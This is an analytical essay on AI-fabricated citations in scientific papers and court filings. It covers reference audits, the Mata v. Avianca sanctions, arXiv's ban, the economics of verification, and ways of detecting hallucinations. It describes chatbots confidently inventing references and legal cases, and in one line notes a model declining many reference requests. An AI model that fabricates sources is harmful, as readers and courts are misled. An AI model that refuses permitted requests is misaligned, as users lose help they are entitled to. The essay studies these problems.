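Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%. In 2025 it reached 1.61%. If ordinary mistakes still occur at the older rate of about 0.9%, they would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

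A second study of computing conferences found a much steeper rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They found 20 papers with at least one fabricated reference in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025, the share was 3.7%.

The two studies used different rules. Sakai and colleagues concentrated on references to arXiv preprints and papers from their own field's conferences, which are easy to look up. They also counted a reference as fabricated if it resembled a real paper but had at least two key details wrong, such as the title and authors. They warn against treating every such reference as a sign of AI. For example, Google Scholar listed one non-existent ACL paper, and an author could have copied that reference in good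 faith.

Copying also spreads small errors. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three AI conferences that cite a well-known 2020 paper, "AugMix", under the same wrong title. The likely source is the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. The reviewers of all 16 papers missed the error or let it stand. An existence check that compared every field of the citation would have caught it.

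### What screening removes

Moderators at arXiv screen papers before they go online, with help from automated tools. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 30,981 papers that they rejected. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in rejected papers as in accepted ones, but 78.8% of all fabricated references were in accepted papers. Moderators aren't expected to audit reference lists, so they probably kept out the rest by rejecting papers for other faults.

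Journals have a duty to review what they publish. The same audit checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The figure excludes papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references, since those have no published version to compare. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer, a copy-editor or the author removed the other 14.7%.

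Journal prestige offered limited protection against fabricated references. The top tenth of PubMed Central journals by scientific impact had markedly fewer of them and the bottom tenth had more, but there was no clear trend in between.

Some editors catch many fabrications. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. His company sells this screening, however, and part of the difference arises because journals reject many weak papers for other reasons. More direct evidence comes from Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, who began checking for fabricated references in 2025. She used plagiarism software to find odd references, then looked them up herself. In January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions for fake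 references.

Publishers rarely correct a paper once it is out. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected in February 2026. The team had not yet published its audit by then, and some of the papers were only weeks old. The figure is therefore mainly evidence of how seldom anyone finds a fabricated reference without searching systematically, and can't be used to judge how publishers respond when told about one.

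### Mata v. Avianca

In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for faults in a filing. In the best-known case of AI-invented citations, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had hit him on a 2019 flight. After Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, Mata's lawyer Peter LoDuca filed a response on 1 March 2023 that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

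LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz had prepared the response, and LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. At a later hearing, Inner City Press reported, LoDuca said he had trusted Schwartz and had read none of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers spotted the problem within two weeks. In their reply of 15 March, they told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions, according to Midpage's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. NBC Chicago reported that the judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't find them either. On 11 and 12 April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them.

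The lawyers then gave the court false information to get more time instead of withdrawing the filing, according to the Louisiana Law Blog (2023). On 25 April, LoDuca filed excerpts from the invented decisions, each attributed to a named judge. The lawyers began to tell the truth only on 25 May, after Castel ordered one of them to show why the court should not punish him.

At the hearing on 8 June, Castel took LoDuca through one of these decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and pointed out that its second paragraph went in a completely different direction from the first. LoDuca said he had not noticed that the case was bogus, and agreed that none of the six cases existed. A careful reader of the excerpt might have become suspicious because of its content rather than its appearance.

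In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) found that the two lawyers and their firm had acted in bad faith, and in his order of 22 June he fined them $5,000 between them. He also told them to write to every judge named on an invented decision and enclose a copy of that decision. Ambrogi (2023) reports in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* that Castel wrote he might not have punished them if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases.

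### Court decisions since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. By autumn 2026 it contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

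Large firms have made the same mistake. In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, had said AI fabrications caused errors in one of its court filings. The firm presumably has more people to check a filing than Mata's lawyers did.

Charlotin's database contains only decisions in which somebody caught the error. If neither the opponent nor the court looks up a fabricated case, it goes unrecorded, so the database can't show what share of fabrications courts miss. To estimate that share, researchers would have to look up every case cited in a random sample of filings, as the audits of scientific papers did with references.

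For the same reason, a plateau in the number of new decisions would be hard to interpret. Lawyers might be filing fewer invented cases, or judges might have stopped writing a decision about each one. Published papers show the trend more directly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found no plateau in its 2025 data, and the *Lancet* audit, which runs a little later, shows a further rise from 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. That increase is small and covers only seven weeks. Journals also take months to publish a paper, so the early 2026 figures largely reflect how people used chatbots in 2025.

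### Did reviewers miss the fabrications or never look?

Reviewers may have examined the fabricated references and taken them for real, or they may never have looked them up. The audits can't distinguish between the two, because a fabricated reference in a published paper looks the same either way.

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their habits and used 94 of the 97 responses. Among the 30 people who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. As authors, 41.5% of all respondents admitted to pasting in reference data without checking it, and 17.3% of those who used AI had cited papers it suggested without reading them.

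The sample is small and self-selected. Respondents probably also overstated how careful they are, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The 80% figure is less damning than it seems, because many reviewers may have had nothing to suspect. If 2% of submissions contained a fabricated reference, about two-thirds of reviewers who each read 20 papers would never encounter one.

Fabrications that anyone could recognise without opening a database reveal more about how closely reviewers read. The "Firstname Lastname" reference in Ansari's sample got into an accepted paper. The reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article searched published reference lists for works by "Doe J" and "Smith J" together, and reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles. Unless the reviewers noticed these names and said nothing, they can't have read the reference lists closely.

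The *Lancet* audit describes a more puzzling case, a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery. Of the 30 references the audit could check, 18 were fabricated. These were correctly formatted, fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024. A reviewer could easily have accepted any one of them. But a specialist who read the whole list would have seen 18 unfamiliar recent papers in a small field, so either the reviewers weren't specialists in that technique or they didn't read the list.

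When people look references up, they find fabrications quickly, as Johnston and Avianca's lawyers did. This suggests that fabrications get through mainly because nobody checks. But a reviewer who sees nothing odd in a reference has little reason to look it up. According to Sakai and colleagues, only people who work very close to the subject of a cited paper are likely to notice that it doesn't exist, and conferences often assign reviewers papers on unfamiliar topics. About two thirds of the affected papers in their study had only one or two references that their software couldn't match.

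A reviewer who can't tell which one or two references to suspect has to check the whole list. The typical paper at these conferences cites 39 works, and in the February 2025 review round each reviewer had about four papers to assess. Checking every reference would have meant looking up roughly 150 works in addition to judging the research.

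## What checking costs and who pays for it

Verification cost is the time, money and expertise that someone needs to establish whether an output is true. If each lookup takes three minutes, a conference reviewer with 150 references needs seven and a half hours just to check that the works exist. The verification cost is usually much higher for support checks, because the reviewer also has to read the works to see whether they support the claims.

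### The steps of a check

To check a statement fully, a reader picks out the claim, finds the source, reads the relevant part and judges whether it supports the claim. Good timings for the separate steps are hard to find, but rough estimates are possible.

Picking out the claim in a reference list takes almost no time, because each entry contains only the claim that a particular work exists. Prose takes longer because one sentence can contain several claims. "Small firms raised their prices because energy costs rose by 41%" contains three, about prices, energy costs and the connection between them, and each may need its own source.

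Finding the source takes seconds if it exists and the link works. If it doesn't exist, the reader has to decide when to stop looking, and a search as thorough as the one by Linardon and colleagues takes many steps. In one month, 16 assistants went through the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier had flagged, or about 158 each. That is about an hour per reference if they worked full time, but they probably had other work, so the true figure is likely lower. These were also the harder cases, since the software had already cleared the easy ones.

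At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, a 6,000-word paper takes 25 minutes to read. A keyword search is faster, but the reader may miss a qualification two pages later.

Judging whether a claim is supported takes expertise as well as time. For a scientific claim, according to Ma (2026) in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, the reader has to work out the author's unstated assumptions, decide whether the methods suit the question, and notice when a limitation admitted in one section undermines a claim in another. Authors know how their claims and evidence fit together, but much of that structure is not explicit in the prose, so everyone who checks the paper has to reconstruct it.

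### When a check is worth making

A check is worth doing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the effort of checking. If 1% of references are wrong and a check takes three minutes, checking a reference is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 300 minutes, because 0.01 × 300 = 3.

| Chance of error | Loss at which a 3-minute check pays | Loss at which a 30-minute check pays |
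|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 1% | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 hours | 500 hours |

The table assumes that a check catches every error. If it misses a third of them, each of these losses rises by half.

Under the rule, an existence check is usually worthwhile for references that a chatbot wrote from memory. Seifi and Seyfi found that GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references when it had no web search. At that rate, a three-minute check saves time on average if a fabricated reference would take up more than 11 minutes of the user's time, and explaining one to an editor would take longer than that. The benefit is less obvious for support checks and for models that make few errors.

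A reader can also use the rule to decide which references to check first, but only if something distinguishes them. Fabricated and real references look alike, so a reader who knows only the model's average error rate has to assign every reference the same chance of being wrong. But some errors would do more damage than others, so it makes sense to check a reference that the main argument depends on before one that supports a passing remark.

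### What changes as models improve

Suppose an author has 1,000 references from a chatbot. Checking each reference takes three minutes and catches any error, while each missed error takes up 200 minutes of the author's time. If 5% of the references are wrong, skipping the checks would take up 10,000 minutes, so the author spends 3,000 minutes checking and no errors get through. A better model then cuts the error rate to 1%. Skipping the checks would now take up only 2,000 minutes, so the author stops checking and ten errors get through.

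The author has saved 1,000 minutes by not checking, but readers may have lost more. If the people who rely on the text also lose 300 minutes to each error, the author and readers together lose 5,000 minutes to the ten errors, more than checking would have taken. The author has no reason to count the time readers lose.

People who keep checking may also become worse at it as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because they gave up sooner on each picture. At those rates, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools in the first case and 3 in the second. When errors are rarer, fewer are missed overall, but each one is more likely to be missed.

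Checking a reference differs from searching a picture. A title search either finds the work or doesn't, even if the previous 99 searches succeeded. Errors are probably easier to miss when checking whether a source supports a claim, since a reader who has found 50 sources accurately cited may start to skim.

### Why spot checks miss a few bad references

Checking only a sample of references can miss the fabricated ones. Suppose 2 references in a list of 40 are fabricated and a reader checks 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are real is (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39), or 56%, so the reader has a 44% chance of finding at least one fabrication. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader has to check 31 references, and to have a 95% chance of finding both, 39.

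If both fabrications were among the ten oddest-looking references, the reader could find them by checking only those ten. Without any such sign of fabrication, the reader can't do better than check a random sample.

Sampling works much better on lists that are mostly invented. In the urology paper from the *Lancet* audit, with 18 fabrications among 30 checkable references, three random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reader who finds one can then check the rest. A quick sample is therefore a good defence against an author who never checked anything, but a poor one against the more common problem of one or two fabrications in an otherwise sound list.

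### Cheap to write, costly to check

According to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), one researcher warned that a fake paper about an experiment he had never performed took 54 seconds to create. If such a paper had 40 references, looking them up at three minutes each would take two hours.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports what it cost to write and to check false or misleading news articles. Seven models wrote the articles, and a fact-checking program built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search investigated them. The table gives average costs per article for five of the models and for all seven together.

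| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratios vary mainly because some models are much cheaper to run than others. The cost of writing differs by a factor of 33, while the most expensive check costs only 40% more than the cheapest. Web searches account for about two-thirds of the cost of checking. Huang and colleagues assumed a price of 2.5 cents per search, which implies that the program made four or five searches per article. They estimated the remaining cost from the length of the program's transcripts.

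In absolute terms, 18 cents is very little, about what someone paid $30 an hour earns in 22 seconds. But it covers only an automatic check, which can be wrong. Paying a person to read the same sources would cost far more.

The ratio matters mostly to people who have to check everything they receive, since the decision rule for a single article compares only the effort of checking it with the loss from an error. Ma argues that science can filter out bad papers only while the effort of checking one, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what researchers can collectively manage. Gault (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If each of the 2026 submissions had 40 references, looking up every reference by hand at three minutes each would take about 80,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for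 500 people.

Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap. People who want many plausible papers can keep using unreliable models even when reliable ones exist. An improved writing model can also produce any number of papers, while someone still has to run an improved checker on each one. The first reason is convincing. The second is weaker for checking whether references exist, because a computer can look up thousands at once, though it may hold for judging whether an argument works.

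Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Authors would spend more time preparing a paper so that every later reader could check it faster. Ma has built a prototype, but the proposal depends on authors filling in the diagram honestly, and a model could fabricate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper.

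*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole economy. In its model, computing steadily lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that skips the check keeps the gain, while other people bear much of the harm, just as the author in the earlier example left readers to deal with ten errors. Automation may also reduce the number of people who can check work, since junior staff learn to judge it by doing the routine tasks that firms now give to machines.

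Parts of this theory fit the evidence better than others. Catalini and colleagues say chatbots succeeded early because people can verify their output in seconds. That is true of a picture or a short piece of code, but not of a chatbot's factual claims. They may also overstate how far checking depends on people, given what Huang and colleagues paid for automatic checks. Catalini and colleagues answer that using one AI to check another creates false confidence, because the two may miss the same errors.

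### Do lawyers save any time?

Law is a good test of whether checking uses up the time AI saves, because lawyers answer for everything they file. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more AI's output needs manual checking, so the net value is often negligible. According to the legal news site Above the Law, the paper concludes that people overestimate AI's value to lawyers because they underestimate the cost of verification. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis. He reasons that as lawyers trust AI with more, mistakes become more costly to their clients.

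*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, replies that lawyers have always verified everything, including memos by junior colleagues. It argues that starting from a mediocre draft still saves time, because editing and checking a draft is faster than writing one. It objects that Yuvaraj has no timings to show otherwise, but it gives none itself, though it refers to a study of firms that use these tools.

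An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose a chatbot saves a lawyer four hours on a filing that cites 20 cases. Confirming that the cases exist takes three minutes each, or one hour in all, and reading them takes 15 minutes each, or five hours. If both count as time added by using AI, the lawyer has lost two hours. But a lawyer who found the cases in a legal database would have had to read them too, so only the hour of existence checks is extra, and the lawyer has gained three hours.

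The answer therefore depends on how much lawyers would otherwise have read. Slaw's critique undermines its own case, because it also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on and reuse citations from old documents. For them, the five hours of reading would be new work, although they should have been doing it already.

A reader's comment below the critique adds that a lawyer who looks for an invented case will never find it and may take a long time to be sure it doesn't exist. How long depends on the citation. The English High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes an invented housing case, "El Gendi", that a barrister cited under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. Anyone who opened the real case would have seen the mismatch at once. Ruling out an invented case cited without a real reference number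 would take longer.

None of this supports the claim that checking always grows until it cancels the savings. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for legal research, where lawyers must check every authority. It is weaker for tasks such as shortening a letter the lawyer wrote, because the lawyer can compare the two versions.

### How much people check

People often skip checks, even when a mistake could hurt them. In a global survey that Ryser and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of employees had done so.

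In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and found that most said they checked outputs. Among those who had met problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they did, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures don't contradict the survey of employees, because Oyemike and colleagues asked whether people verified outputs at all, and someone who sometimes checks may still skip it at other times. The answers are also self-reported.

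Oyemike and colleagues use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work users do when an AI system doesn't suit their circumstances. Checking is part of that work, and it is harder in some places than others. Mobile data may be expensive, the connection may fail, and the relevant source may be behind a paywall. The people who face these obstacles may also have the most to check, because models have less training text about African history, institutions and medical practice.

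*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found a similar mismatch among people without lawyers. It analysed 153 accounts on the discussion site Reddit by people who had used AI for legal advice, and 5,341 reactions to them. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to judge the advice before acting on it. Most accounts didn't mention any checking. Some of these writers may have checked without saying so, but a layperson facing eviction is poorly placed to check a point of housing law. Comparing several models takes little effort, though it can mislead if they make the same mistake. Asking on Reddit passes the work to strangers, who may not be lawyers either.

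### Courts and arXiv put the duty on the person who submits

In the Ayinde judgment, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It also expects heads of chambers and managing partners to make sure everyone they lead complies.

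The judgment changes the calculation in the decision rule, because a lawyer who files a fake case can expect a referral to the regulator, and public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient penalty. The court can also make a "wasted costs" order, which requires the lawyer to pay the expenses that the mistake caused the other side. The lawyer who skipped the check then pays for it, but only after someone on the other side has done the work and found the error.

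*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites law as a field where penalties keep people checking, because attorneys now lose more by skipping the check than by doing it. The incentive is real, but the paper overstates its effect, since lawyers have kept citing invented cases in filings after *Mata v. Avianca*. The penalty deters lawyers only in proportion to their chance of being caught, and some still don't know they are at risk.

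Professional penalties also don't apply to people who represent themselves in court. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee counts at least 38 UK decisions that involve fabricated material. People who represented themselves were responsible in 21 of them and lawyers in 10. When someone without a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent and the court usually have to do the checking.

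arXiv adopted a similar rule for researchers in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Fabricated references count, and so do a chatbot's remarks left in the text. According to ETV Bharat (2026), one offence is enough. A moderator has to flag it, a section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. Aaron Tay, a data librarian in Singapore, notes that Dietterich set out the policy on X and in an interview with *Nature*, while arXiv published no formal page.

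Some researchers objected. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes James Miller, an economist at Smith College, who asked what an author should do about a citation in a language that only a co-author can read. His complaint is fair for a support check but less persuasive for an existence check, since an author can match a title and a list of names without understanding the work. If five authors each checked all 40 references, they would make 200 checks when 40 would cover the list. They can divide the list instead, but then each author relies on the others to check carefully.

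The doubt about enforcement appears in the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. arXiv's volunteer moderators can't look up every reference, but they may not have to, because one fabricated reference is enough for a ban. If an author has fabricated two of 40 references, ten random checks would find at least one of them 44% of the time, and most authors would find that risk of a year's ban alarming. Spot checks can therefore deter careless authors even though they are a poor way to clean up a reference list. However, moderators probably make far fewer than ten checks per paper.

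The ban also mainly encourages the easier check, which is whether a cited work exists. An invented reference is easy to prove, whereas authors can defend a misused source as a matter of interpretation. Someone who wants only to avoid the penalty can confirm that every work exists without reading any of them.

In October 2026, arXiv also limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. According to Gault, Dietterich said a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. The limit protects the moderators without requiring them to check anything, but it also restricts careful researchers who write a lot.

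### Should developers pay more?

These rules leave out the companies that make the models. The strongest reason to include them is that users repeat the same kind of check. If a million people each ask for a list of 40 references and spend three minutes checking each one, they spend two million hours in total. A developer that prevented most of the fabrications would save much of that time and protect people who can't check for themselves.

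Developers currently have limited reason to take those hours into account. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward a model for guessing. If developers had to compensate people for some of the harm, guessing could cost them money. Catalini and colleagues recommend broadly similar liability rules, so that firms that deploy unverified systems bear more of the risk they create.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that legal fabrications are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. This matters for liability because predictable harm is harder to excuse. Lawyers can foresee the risk too. The paper lists guidance from the American Bar Association and several states telling lawyers to understand what these tools can't do, so foreseeability strengthens the case against a careless lawyer as much as the case against a developer.

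The best argument for keeping users responsible for checking is that only they know what an answer is for. The same invented date could end up in a pub quiz or a court filing, and the developer can't tell which answers are worth checking. Users who expected compensation might also check less, and a developer that paid for every error might train its model to refuse too often. Claude Opus 4.8 already declines many requests for a reference, which leaves the user to find one elsewhere. Liability would do little about people who deliberately choose an unreliable model, the group Ma worries about.

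These objections apply less to existence checks than to support checks. Finding out whether a paper exists doesn't require knowing the user's purpose, so a developer can do it once, before the user sees the answer. Whether the paper supports the user's argument may depend on what the argument is, and the user has to judge that anyway.

A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes leaves all of this work with the user, because it doesn't make any of the checks quicker. A warning attached to particular statements could save the user a lot of time. If it flagged 5 references in a list of 40, and those 5 included the two fabricated ones, the user could find both in 15 minutes instead of two hours.

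## Whether a model can tell the reader which statements to doubt

If readers can't judge from the look of an answer what to check, the model might be able to tell them. It could mark the statements most likely to be wrong, leave out details it hasn't memorised, or decline to answer.

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". The same model writes both the hedges and the statements, so hedges, like any other feature of the text, help the reader only if they accompany a larger share of false statements than of true ones. Suppose that, in the imaginary list of 1,000 references, 100 of them fabricated, the model hedges on 60 of the fabricated references and 90 of the real ones. Then 40% of the hedged references are fabricated, compared with about 5% of the others. If the model instead hedges on a fifth of each kind, the hedges don't help, because 10% of the hedged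 references are fabricated, the same as in the whole list.

### Why calibration isn't enough

A model can also express doubt as a number. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence are true. Suppose two models each write 100 references, of which 75 are real, and state a confidence for each.

| Model | Stated confidence | References | Real | Fabricated |
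|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| B | 45% | 40 | 18 | 22 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. A reader with time for 40 checks would find 22 of model B's 25 fabrications by looking up the references it marked 45%. The same number of checks would find only about 10 of model A's. A model's stated confidence saves the reader time only if it differs between true and false statements, which researchers call discrimination.

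Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This average, the expected calibration error, ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The average error also differed by subject and was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

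These low errors were easy to achieve because the models were right 85% to 91% of the time. Judging by how much accuracy varied between specialties, each of the six models would probably have had a lower calibration error if it had answered "90" every time. A doctor could not have used that answer to decide which diagnoses to check. Underconfidence also raises the error, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to conclude from an error of 0.10 that at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong.

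### Asking the same question ten times

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Each looked like a fact on its own, but together they showed that the model hadn't memorised the date. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of disagreement into a measurement:

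1. Ask the model the same question ten times. The software picks words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is entropy. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, it is

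semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of the answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. Groups of six, three and one give 0.90, and ten different answers give 2.30.

In one test, a version of Meta's Llama 2 was asked what a protein called STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transports fats. In one answer, the model wrote that STARD10 restrains a pathway called mTOR. In further attempts, it gave the protein a role in the cell's internal skeleton, in the exchange of DNA during the formation of sex cells, and in the breakdown of fats. All of these answers read like sentences from a textbook.

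Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that measured variation in wording instead of meaning reached 69%, because it counted paraphrases as disagreement.

The method also works on longer texts, but it takes more effort. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three times. Comparing these answers with the original claims identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

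Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When the model dated the launch of a British satellite television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the dates as different and raised a false alarm. References would probably cause the same problem, since one answer may include page numbers that another leaves out.

Later methods still compare several answers to the same question but measure the disagreement differently. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often an answer's words, or close synonyms, appear in the other answers, and treats rare words as suspect. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge gives incompatible answers on different attempts.

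A user can do a rough check by hand, asking for the same reference in several new conversations. If the co-authors change each time, most of the lists must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the details are right, because a model can repeat an error.

### Errors that survive rewording

Semantic entropy can't detect a fabrication that the model produces every time. Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't help with misconceptions learned from the training text or with systematic errors in reasoning. An invented reference that appeared in all ten answers would have an entropy of 0, like a real one.

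Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how persistent errors are in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked the models factual questions without web search, then reworded each question and varied the instructions and settings. For 62% of the questions that a model first got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, every variation produced a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.

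An error counts as persistent here even if the wrong answer changes each time. DeepSeek's wrong birthdays would count if no rewording produced the right date, yet semantic entropy would flag them because the dates differ. The 36% therefore includes errors that comparing answers can catch.

The researchers then told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of persistent errors without any expression of doubt fell from 36% to 4%. This suggests that a model can often produce a warning when instructed to. However, a single expression of doubt among all the variations removed a question from this group, so someone who asked only once might still have received a confident wrong answer.

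Seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty missed about half of the persistent errors that remained. They more often flagged questions on which the model had expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they define a hallucination as a confident error. That seems too harsh, since the original answer to such a question may have contained no hedge, and a flag would then have helped the reader.

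### Whether hedges reflect the model's confidence

Well-placed hedges could show a reader which statements to doubt without running ten extra queries for each one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use hedges consistently. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by generating more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the results for each hedge. If a model always used "perhaps" at the same level of confidence, a reader could learn what it meant, even if people use the word differently.

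Most models didn't come close to this. The average confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions predicted the confidence on similar questions with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different kind of question, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges also had similar average confidence, although the models' confidence in individual sentences varied widely.

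The models' hedges ranked in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the unhedged sentences that Liu and Cohan included in the ranking. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A smaller Qwen3 model showed no such drop. For most of the models, a reader can probably learn something from whether a statement is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "it is likely". Even then, the reader learns about the consistency of the model's answers and not their truth, since a falsehood that the model repeats in every answer counts as confident.

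The wording of an answer affects how much readers rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated trivia task, varying the phrase that introduced the answer. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences are a problem if models use the phrases almost interchangeably.

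### What readers believe and what the model's probabilities show

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it had assigned, which the participants never saw.

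Those probabilities ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time. The model therefore had information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached the reader. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Preference training may favour detailed and convincing explanations, or a model that has already written an answer may then generate whatever text best fits it.

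In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its real confidence. The surer the model said it was, the more they believed the answer. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

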